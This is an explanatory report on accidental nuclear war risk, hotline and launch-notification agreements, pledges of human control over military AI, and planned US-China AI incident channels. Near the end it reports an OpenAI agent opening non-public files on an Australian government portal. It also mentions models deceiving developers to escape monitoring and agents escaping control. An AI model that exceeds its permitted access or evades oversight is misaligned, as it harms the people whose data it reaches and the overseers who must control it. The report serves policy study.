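Other features push the estimate down. The model treats false alarms as random and unrelated, so it leaves out the cycle of alerts that worried Bracken. It also has no separate branch for a misread exercise such as Able Archer, although Barrett's later RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, includes training exercises among the events that could start an inadvertent war. The researchers advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific results.

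Estimates that cover every route to nuclear war are similar. The engineer Martin Hellman put the failure rate of deterrence at roughly 1 percent a year, and Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, calculated a probability of more than 50 percent over 66 years, or about 1 percent a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and any method that assumes no prior knowledge and then accounts for several decades without a nuclear war will produce a figure near 1 percent. The simplest such method, which treats every annual probability as equally likely at the start, gives 1 in 68 after 66 years without a nuclear war, using no information about radars, computers or presidents.

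In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman thinks a detailed engineering analysis of deterrence is promising but would need much more research. It would also need better data. NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm counts in the mid-1980s, so in 2013 Barrett and colleagues had to estimate the risk from 30-year-old figures.

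## 1963–2026: Measures against accidental nuclear war

Nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk of accidental war, but from 1963 governments agreed on a series of measures to reduce it. Most of these let one government explain an event to another before the other misread it. They work best when the event is real, because somebody can account for it. They help much less when a country's own computer produces a false warning, because no other government can see the attack it reports.

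### The hotline

Officials had discussed a direct link between Washington and Moscow since 1954, but only the Cuban missile crisis led them to build one, according to PNND, a network of legislators. In October 1962, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, was still giving urgent messages to a Western Union runner. He later recalled praying that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

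The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on June 20, 1963. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) reserves the link for use in "time of emergency". Each government must keep its own end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a first step to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*, the United States wanted to keep the link mainly for military crises that moved too fast for normal diplomacy.

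The first hotline carried typed messages, which gave leaders time to read and think before replying. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were on their way to help the USS *Liberty*, an intelligence ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Soviet crews nearby could see the aircraft but could not tell why they were flying. Leaders also used the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the two governments went on to use it dozens of times.

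No public record shows either government using the hotline to settle a false alarm of a missile attack. There was rarely time to use it. Officers dismissed the November 1979 alarm, for example, in under six minutes. A denial would also have been weak evidence, because a government that had launched an attack would probably deny it too. In the earlier example of a crisis week, an alarm has about a 34 percent chance of being real. If the other side would deny attacking in 99 of 100 false alarms and in 90 of 100 real attacks (invented figures), its denial lowers that chance only to 32 percent.

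Johnson's message was more believable because Soviet officers could check its explanation by watching where the aircraft went. Advance notice of a launch is better still, since an attacker would not normally want to draw attention to the launch site.

### The duty to report accidents

The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 came out of the SALT negotiations rather than from any single incident. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of launch notifications by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), reports that the Americans preferred a duty to notify, while Soviet negotiators sought safeguards against unauthorized launches, joint action if a third country attacked, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The agreement mostly follows the American approach.

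Under the agreement, each government must immediately tell the other about an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. It must do the same if its warning system detects unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with that system or its communications, provided the event could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory toward the other country. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

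The duty to report unidentified objects comes closest to addressing false alarms, but it does not clearly cover a computer fault or stray test data. Neither side seems to have invoked it, even when Moscow complained about the alarm of November 1979. The government with the problem also decides whether there is a risk of war, and the alarm may be over before that government knows enough to decide. France and Britain signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union in 1976 and 1977, but without the duty to announce launches.

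The American and Soviet navies reached a more practical agreement. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low near the American carrier *Essex* off Norway. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 forbids certain maneuvers, provides special signals and requires a yearly meeting. The meetings have continued except in 1994, 2004 and 2014. Alberque and colleagues suggest that the agreement survived because naval officers negotiated it and run it themselves, somewhat insulated from politics.

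### Notice before a launch

In 1982 Congress, impatient with the lack of progress, ordered the Pentagon to suggest new ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war. A working group associated with Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow in November 1983, the month of Able Archer. At the time, the Soviet government refused to discuss such measures except as part of a full arms treaty. Two years later in Geneva, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to study the idea.

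The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two governments approved in September 1987 were more modest. Translators and technical staff in each capital exchange the notices that other agreements require, while leaders keep the hotline for crises. The protocol starts with the launch notices required in 1971. Over time the governments added most of their other arms control notices, and this routine traffic makes a failure less likely to go unnoticed than it would be on a channel kept for emergencies.

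The launch notification agreement of May 1988, whose text FAS has also posted, gave the centers one of their main jobs. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every ICBM or SLBM launch, whatever its direction. The notice includes the planned date, launch area and impact area, and stays valid for four days. The 1971 rule had covered only missiles heading out of national territory toward the other country. SALT II would have widened that rule somewhat, but it never entered into force.

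A warning crew can compare the notice with what its sensors detect. If a single missile rises from the announced area and heads for the announced target, it is almost certainly the test. An attacker could disguise a first missile as an announced test, but would have to launch it where the other side was already looking. The agreement would have applied to the Soviet submarine launches that alarmed NORAD in March 1980.

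Alberque and colleagues found no reports that either government had interrupted these notices. A 1989 companion agreement requires two weeks' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers each year. It would not have covered Able Archer, which involved no real bombers.

### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than those usually launched there and climbed to about 1,450 kilometers. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it. To the radar crew, its track looked like that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea.

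Stanislav Petrov had argued that nobody would start a war with so few missiles. That argument was less reassuring in 1995, because Russian planners had long feared that a single warhead exploding at high altitude might blind their radars just before a larger attack.

Norway's foreign ministry had notified Russia and other countries of the launch and its possible dates weeks in advance. Russian officials received the notice but did not get it to the radar crews, and nobody has fully explained where it stopped.

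The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his officers activated the briefcase that allowed him to take part in a decision to launch. He conferred with his defense minister and the chief of the General Staff while the radar tracked the rocket. Within minutes they could see that it was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. The next day Yeltsin announced that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

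Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, argued in 1997 that accounts of the incident exaggerated the danger. The warning system had passed the information upward, as it was supposed to, and the officers had correctly rejected the threat. Yeltsin also had political reasons to look in command during an unpopular war in Chechnya. If Russia still followed the Soviet procedure that Pavel Podvig describes, its leaders would in any case have waited for a nuclear explosion before launching. But the alarm did reach the president while it was still in progress, which no American false alarm is known to have done.

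The 1988 agreement did not apply to Norway's research rocket, because Norway was not a party to it and the rocket was not an ICBM. The 1963 hotline memorandum required each government to deliver messages to its own leader, but no similar rule required Russia to pass Norway's notice to the people watching the radar. Norway gave notice in one diplomatic letter, and its usefulness depended on Russian offices that had no routine for handling it.

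### The warning center that never opened

In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Clinton agreed to exchange data from their warning systems, to make a false warning less likely to cause a launch. The scare of 1995 had helped persuade both governments, and Russia's satellite network was by then in poor repair. The two countries held a trial run around January 1, 2000, when many people feared computers would misread the new date. For about three weeks, Russian officers sat beside American ones at an Air Force base in Colorado and watched American warning data.

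A permanent version, the Joint Data Exchange Center, was to follow in Moscow under a June 2000 agreement. It would operate around the clock, with 16 Americans, 19 Russians and 62 Russian support staff. Each side would report launches detected by its own satellites and radars, with the time, type of missile, direction, launch area and predicted impact. The center would first cover the two countries' own ICBMs and SLBMs. Later phases would add shorter-range missiles, launches by other countries, and objects or experiments in space that might confuse a warning system.

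This was the most direct attempt to deal with false alarms, because it would have given each country data from a second set of sensors to compare with its own. The comparison would have been most useful for launches by third countries. A Russian general could not rely on American satellites to rule out an American attack, since the United States would control the data. If the data stopped during a crisis, he might also take that as a sign of attack, much as SAC did when it lost contact with Thule in 1961.

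Alberque and colleagues attribute the failure to both small and large disputes. The two sides could not agree on who would pay, who would be liable for accidents, and what taxes applied. The administration of George W. Bush, which took office in January 2001, cared more about missile defense than about the center. Russia refused to carry out a related agreement on launch notices while the United States was working on missile defenses with NATO in Europe. In April 2008 Bush told Vladimir Putin he was worried that somebody might misunderstand a test launch and start a nuclear war, which was the problem the center was meant to address. Talks continued under Barack Obama, but the two governments gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

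A looser arrangement, the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, did take effect. It commits its members to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, but China, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined. Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any, and the United States did not start until 2010.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defense ministries in 2008. American officials expected Beijing to treat a call as urgent, as Moscow had. Freeman and McFarland list a series of disappointments:

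| Event | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999: American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refuses Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001: an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2022: the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visits Taiwan | The American defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs chairman cannot reach their counterparts |
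| 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The Chinese defense minister refuses the defense secretary's call |

In the autumn of 2020, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, used the defense link to tell his Chinese counterpart that no surprise attack was coming. American officials had learned, partly through unofficial meetings between experts, that the Chinese military feared one before the US presidential election. China had first used the link on its own initiative in 2019.

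Freeman and McFarland think Beijing answered in 2020 because it believed it might be in danger. In most other crises, it sees a reason not to answer. Chinese officials compare American proposals for crisis hotlines to seatbelts for speeding drivers, because they expect American ships and aircraft to come closer to China if a collision seems less dangerous. Some Chinese strategists also regard a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, which a quick reassurance would waste. The Chinese system also discourages lower-ranking officers from speaking to foreigners until the leadership has decided what to say, which can take days.

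Ruhl has proposed a written channel that lets a junior officer confirm receipt without replying. This could get around the slow hierarchy, but it would not help if China's leaders prefer to keep Washington guessing. None of these episodes involved a missile warning, so they are imperfect evidence of how Beijing would act if its radars showed an attack. The 2020 call gives some reason to expect that it would respond better than it did in these episodes.

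India had a working hotline to Pakistan in March 2022 but did not use it to report an accidental missile launch. The missile, a BrahMos cruise missile launched on March 9, flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan before crashing. Nobody was killed. India publicly admitted the accident only 48 hours later. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile for retaliation but held back because its officers suspected that something had gone wrong. India later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

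India and Pakistan had agreements on similar events, but neither clearly covered this launch. Since 2005 they have given each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but BrahMos is a cruise missile and this was not a test. A 2007 agreement requires them to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but India described this missile as unarmed. India could still have called Pakistan, because their directors of military operations had been able to telephone each other since 1971. A call in the first few minutes would have made it harder to believe that India launched the missile deliberately, as some Pakistani leaders still do, according to Alberque and colleagues.

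### Hawaii and the fail-safe reviews

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, people in Hawaii received a phone message saying that a ballistic missile was approaching, that they should seek shelter, and that this was not a drill. North Korea had tested its first ICBMs the year before. The state's emergency agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones.

The Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a change of shift. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert said he believed the attack was real. The software let him send it without a second person's approval, and nobody had prepared a message to cancel a false alert.

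The agency took only about three minutes to confirm with the military's Pacific Command that there was no missile. The alert began outside the nuclear command system and had no way to set off a launch, but other governments might have misread it. North Korean officers who saw Americans running for shelter might have concluded that Washington was about to attack and was expecting retaliation. There is no evidence that they did, but Soviet intelligence officers in the 1980s had been told to look for signs such as civil defense activity.

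Reviews inside the nuclear command system have been less frequent. From 1990 to 1992 a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, examined American safeguards against unauthorized and mistaken use. Afterward, the Navy fitted coded locks to its missile submarines, which had long lacked them. In December 2021 Congress ordered another independent review, which was to include cyberattacks. A country can conduct a fail-safe review without a foreign partner, and the review can cover computers and procedures that no notification agreement covers. Much of the work is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether reviewers find the right faults or whether anyone repairs them.

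### The dispute over lowering alert

Even with better communication, a president still has only a few minutes to decide. Critics of high alert want to change that by making missiles slower to launch, which is usually called de-alerting. Crews could open a safety switch inside each silo, so that someone would have to visit the missile before it could fire. Or they could store the warheads separately, so that a launch would take days or weeks and a false alarm would end long before anyone could act on it.

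In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ended the round-the-clock alert of American bombers and ordered 450 older Minuteman missiles to stand down. Gorbachev responded by taking about 500 Soviet ICBMs off alert. Both governments were about to retire these forces or could spare them. In 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin also agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but crews can restore the old targets very quickly, so the agreement does not give either side more time to think.

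The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review gave the main objection to going further. If both sides had made their missiles slower to launch and a crisis then began, each would have a reason to return its own to readiness before the other did. The side that was ahead might attack before the other caught up.

The danger that one side will rearm first and strike depends partly on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose each side has removed the warheads from its 400 missiles and can restore 20 missiles a day. A government that starts two days early will have 40 missiles ready while its rival has none. Those missiles can threaten a tenth of the rival's silos if they carry one warhead each, or all of them if they carry ten. The temptation to strike is weaker if the rival has submarines at sea, because they could still retaliate.

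The objection is therefore strongest against removing warheads from large missiles and weakest for a country with a secure submarine force. It doesn't apply to the simpler step of keeping the missiles ready but removing launch on warning from the war plans, because there would be nothing to race to restore. Supporters of the present posture would still object that this gives up the uncertainty that Harold Brown and later officials valued as a deterrent. The change would also do more to protect against an American mistake than to reassure Moscow, which could not verify it.

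George W. Bush and Barack Obama both accepted parts of the critics' case but kept the high-alert posture. As a candidate, Bush warned that it might carry "unacceptable risks" of accidental or unauthorized launch. Obama called for launch under attack to play a smaller role in planning. The National Security Archive suggests that they may have kept the posture to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

### After New START

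New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits informally, but Washington did not reply, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had also provided for twice-yearly data exchanges, notices of force movements, inspections, and a commission for settling disputes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. Much of this work had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections ended when the pandemic began in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

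The treaty never limited alert levels, so its end did not by itself make any missile quicker to launch. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that about 2,100 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian. Any agreement to take some of these warheads off high alert would need inspections, and the two countries no longer have a treaty that provides for inspections.

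The 1988 and 1989 notification agreements are separate from New START and remain in force. Russia said in 2023 that it was still announcing its launches. In November 2024 it notified Washington before firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said the warning went through the risk reduction center 30 minutes before the launch. The 1988 agreement covers only ICBMs and SLBMs, so Russia was probably not obliged to send the warning. It did so even though the United States was arming Ukraine, because American satellites would detect the launch and the launch might be misread.

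Alberque and colleagues infer from the lack of public accusations that both countries have kept up their notices since February 2026. The inference is reasonable, though most information about compliance is confidential. On the day the treaty expired, the American command in Europe announced that high-level military talks with Russia, suspended in 2021, would resume.

The larger gap is with China, which has had an agreement with Russia since 2009 to announce certain launches but has none with the United States, possibly because notices would help American intelligence prepare to watch its tests. In 2021, China tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined. The Pentagon says China is also developing the ability to launch on warning, which would make a misunderstood American test more dangerous. Encouragingly, on September 25, 2024, China notified the United States and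 several other countries before its first ICBM test over the Pacific since 1980.

On November 19, 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The promise is one sentence long in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that it includes no deadline, format or commitment to a treaty.

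### Human control over nuclear decisions

As armed forces began to use artificial intelligence to analyze data and plan operations, governments faced a new version of the question Soviet designers had considered with Perimeter, whether to automate launch. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, but both governments published it in similar words in their accounts of the meeting.

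On November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from the same interview. The first has humans taking part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the second says only that "no major military operation" should start without a person being involved. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and the three-power declaration does not mention AI.

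This is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations, but being "involved" is a lower standard than having control. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation without examining it is still involved. Because there is no text, neither government can hold the other to a particular version.

Both pledges concern the decision to use force, but the false alarms of the Cold War arose at an earlier step, when machines reported attacks that were not happening. In June 1980, people remained in control of the American weapons, but a faulty chip still led bomber crews to start their engines. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack, or wrongly expressed high confidence in one, the president would still make the decision, but would base it on bad information. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council in Washington, told VOA that commanders under wartime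 pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He added that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

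## 2024–2026: Channels for AI incidents between governments

A pledge to keep people in charge of weapons does not cover an AI system that does something nobody ordered, such as breaking into a computer in another country. This is one kind of AI incident, which is serious harm or an unauthorized action that an AI system causes through malfunction, misuse or loss of control. In 2024 researchers proposed a standing link for governments to explain such incidents to each other, and in 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up.

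### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks mainly as a way to manage security risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seemed to see them more as part of a wider effort to steady relations. The two governments then held no official AI talks for two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents.

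Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on May 19. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, written soon after the visit, found no similar American statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did say that the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

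Some Chinese scholars wanted the talks to cover incidents as well. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, collected their views. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and listed communication about incidents as one of the narrow subjects on which the two countries could realistically cooperate. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, also favored exchanging incident reports, but only on equal terms. In Cai's view, China would not accept rules for assessing risk that the United States had written alone.

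The agreement came out of trade negotiations. From September 20 to 23, the two countries' trade teams met in New York and Washington and placed the AI dialogue under their existing consultations, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge. They also held a first session of the dialogue, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. By China's count, some reports were wrong to describe the November talks as the first.

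Each government then published its own short text. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. China's text followed a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

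The White House and China's State Council wrote nearly identical passages on AI, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel", so neither claimed the channel already existed. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by" November, and the State Council wrote "in" November.

The two texts differ most in what they call the technology. The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "SI". Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

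This could become a practical problem, because "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any person. *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Fakti, describes the channel as covering systems that the two governments define as superintelligence. That is probably a misreading of Trump's term, but a duty officer who read it the same way might decide that an ordinary AI agent loose in a hospital's network was not covered.

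Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The published texts name no office on either side and set no deadline for a reply.

Putting the AI dialogue under the trade talks makes Bessent and He responsible for it. They meet often and can reach their leaders quickly. But they also negotiate over tariffs, and the United States tightened its restrictions on chip technology for China shortly before the November summit. The trade truce was due to expire in January. If it collapsed, Bessent and He would be on opposite sides of the dispute while still responsible for the AI dialogue.

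China's list also included a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication. A crisis communication working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The published texts do not connect this work to the AI channel, so it is unclear which channel a government would use if an AI system got into a military network.

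### November in New York and Shenzhen

Bessent gave a somewhat fuller account on November 10 in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The two governments planned a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted that phrase the following week. In September he had mentioned other possible subjects, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The article also reported that Beijing wanted the United Nations to have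 the central role in governing AI, a role that Washington's bilateral approach does not provide for.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. China said there would be more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said the two leaders also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Xi spoke more broadly about preventing security risks from AI and keeping it under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

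The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not explain what they would be or when officials would negotiate them. The phrase still marked a change from before the September summit, when he had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

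Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting give no threshold for using the channel, no contact office and no form of notice. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. The lack of detail in November fits his view, though officials may have been working on the channel without announcing it.

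### Three designs

Researchers have published more detail on these channels than governments have. The earliest of the three main proposals is Christian Ruhl's call for an AI incidents hotline, which the website *Lawfare* published in 2024. The other two come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization in Washington. One is a standing dialogue modeled on the maritime safety talks between the American and Chinese militaries. The other is a notification channel, which *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh) outlined after the May summit. The entries below for the maritime model are based on how the existing talks work.

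| | Hotline (Ruhl) | Dialogue on the maritime model | Notification channel (Karson and Koh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that needs an urgent message | A regular meeting date | An event that needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Staff | Officers who can acknowledge a message without answering it | Practitioners from both sides | Diplomats backed by technical agencies |
| Protocol | Written messages | Review of past incidents and agreed rules | Voluntary factual notices and routine exchanges |
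| Existing hotlines | A new line of the same kind | Still needed for emergencies | A separate civilian channel |
| Best suited to | Misreading | Malfunction and misreading, after the event | Malfunction and misuse |

None of these designs is mainly for deliberate attacks. A government that has ordered an attack has little reason to report it, and the victim will want to protest or retaliate rather than exchange technical information. Once an incident has been attributed to a state, Karson and Koh explicitly leave it to other mechanisms. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, told VOA that potential incidents include accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. If either kind involved nuclear command systems, she said, the message should quickly reach both leaders.

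In an emergency, however, the affected government may not know whether the incident was accidental or deliberate. CISS, Xiao's center at Tsinghua, has warned that governments could easily misinterpret AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. If officials may use the channel only for accidents, the affected government has to decide that the incident was an accident before it can ask about it. It would be safer to let either side ask about any event and exclude only arguments over blame.

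Karson and Koh define an incident as a sudden event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable. Their examples are an autonomous system that malfunctions, a model stolen and spread beyond anyone's control, and a compromised system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries.

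They doubt that the existing hotlines could handle AI incidents. A call on the defense link requires 48 hours' notice, and the people on it are not AI specialists. The two governments also have no agreed terms for describing an AI incident. If a general said that "an agent escaped", his counterpart might not know whether he meant a person, a program or a biological weapon.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, handle the American end, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main technical contact with AI companies. The foreign ministry could handle the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Karson and Koh prefer civilian offices because a political quarrel is more likely to disrupt military ones. Routine messages between emergencies would keep the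 staff in practice.

The history of the US-China maritime talks supports this preference for civilian offices. The two militaries signed their maritime agreement in 1998, and officers now meet twice a year to review encounters between their ships and aircraft. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

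The maritime talks resumed, and officers met in Shanghai in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The officers agreed on topics for 2027. Regular meetings also give engineers a chance to settle definitions before they need them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" first. But the maritime model is slow. If meetings take place in May and November, an incident in June may go unexplained for five months.

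Ruhl's design would be faster because a junior officer could confirm receipt at once. But the sender would still not know whether the other side believed the message or whether the right technical staff had seen it.

An American objection to all three designs is that China might ask for concessions in return for taking part. Karson and Koh answer that neither side can easily use the channel as leverage if both think they need it. They see signs that both do in American concern about Mythos, an advanced model that Anthropic released only to a limited group, and in Xi's warnings about "technological loss of control". China's 2025 emergency plan also listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This evidence shows that both governments worry about AI, but not that they worry equally about the same incidents, and the side that expects to need fewer explanations can still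 bargain.

False notices are a harder problem, because a government that had intruded deliberately could blame a runaway agent to avoid retaliation. A notice would be more convincing if it gave the activity's start and end times and the computers it came from, which the victim could check against its own records. It would be more convincing still if it arrived before the victim had detected anything. But those technical details may reveal a company's weaknesses or a government's surveillance methods. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

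### What companies have to report

AI agents run on computers that private companies own or rent, and those companies keep the records of what each agent did. A government may notice an intrusion into its own networks or hear of one from a victim, but it usually cannot tell which company's agent was responsible, whether anyone told the agent to act, or whether the agent is still running. It depends on the company for that information, so even with a perfectly reliable line to Beijing, a State Department official could report only what the company had found and had chosen or been required to share.

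Triolo concluded that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling each other about them. Karson and Koh agree that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, but they would start negotiating the channel anyway, because that will take time and AI is advancing quickly.

The main American requirement to report AI incidents now in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

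The definition is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), only if somebody dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk.

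New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter limit of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A code of practice, which companies can sign to demonstrate that they comply, turns this phrase into deadlines for a first report:

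| Type of incident | Days after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or establishes that one has occurred, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report months after the event and still comply with the law. This may be unavoidable, because a company cannot report an incident it does not know about, but it makes the quality of monitoring as important as the deadline.

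The reports also do not go to the officials who would handle a diplomatic channel. California's law allows its emergency office to pass them to the federal government but does not require it to. None of the three laws requires anyone to notify a foreign government outside the European Union, even if the incident happened on that government's computers.

### The Australian portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event. The company took at least 44 days to learn what had happened, then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

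A duty to notify could have shortened only the second delay. A report on September 10 would have missed New York's 72-hour limit and the European code's five-day limit, whatever day in August OpenAI learned of the access. It would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI learned on August 26 or later. These comparisons are hypothetical, because the deadlines apply to reports to regulators and opening files may not meet any of the legal definitions of an incident. It probably does not meet California's, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

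A channel that also carried questions might have shortened the first delay. If Australian officials had noticed the access in June and asked Washington about it, OpenAI could have been prompted to search its records weeks earlier. For this to work, the American office would need to know whom to call at each major developer, and the company would have to answer.

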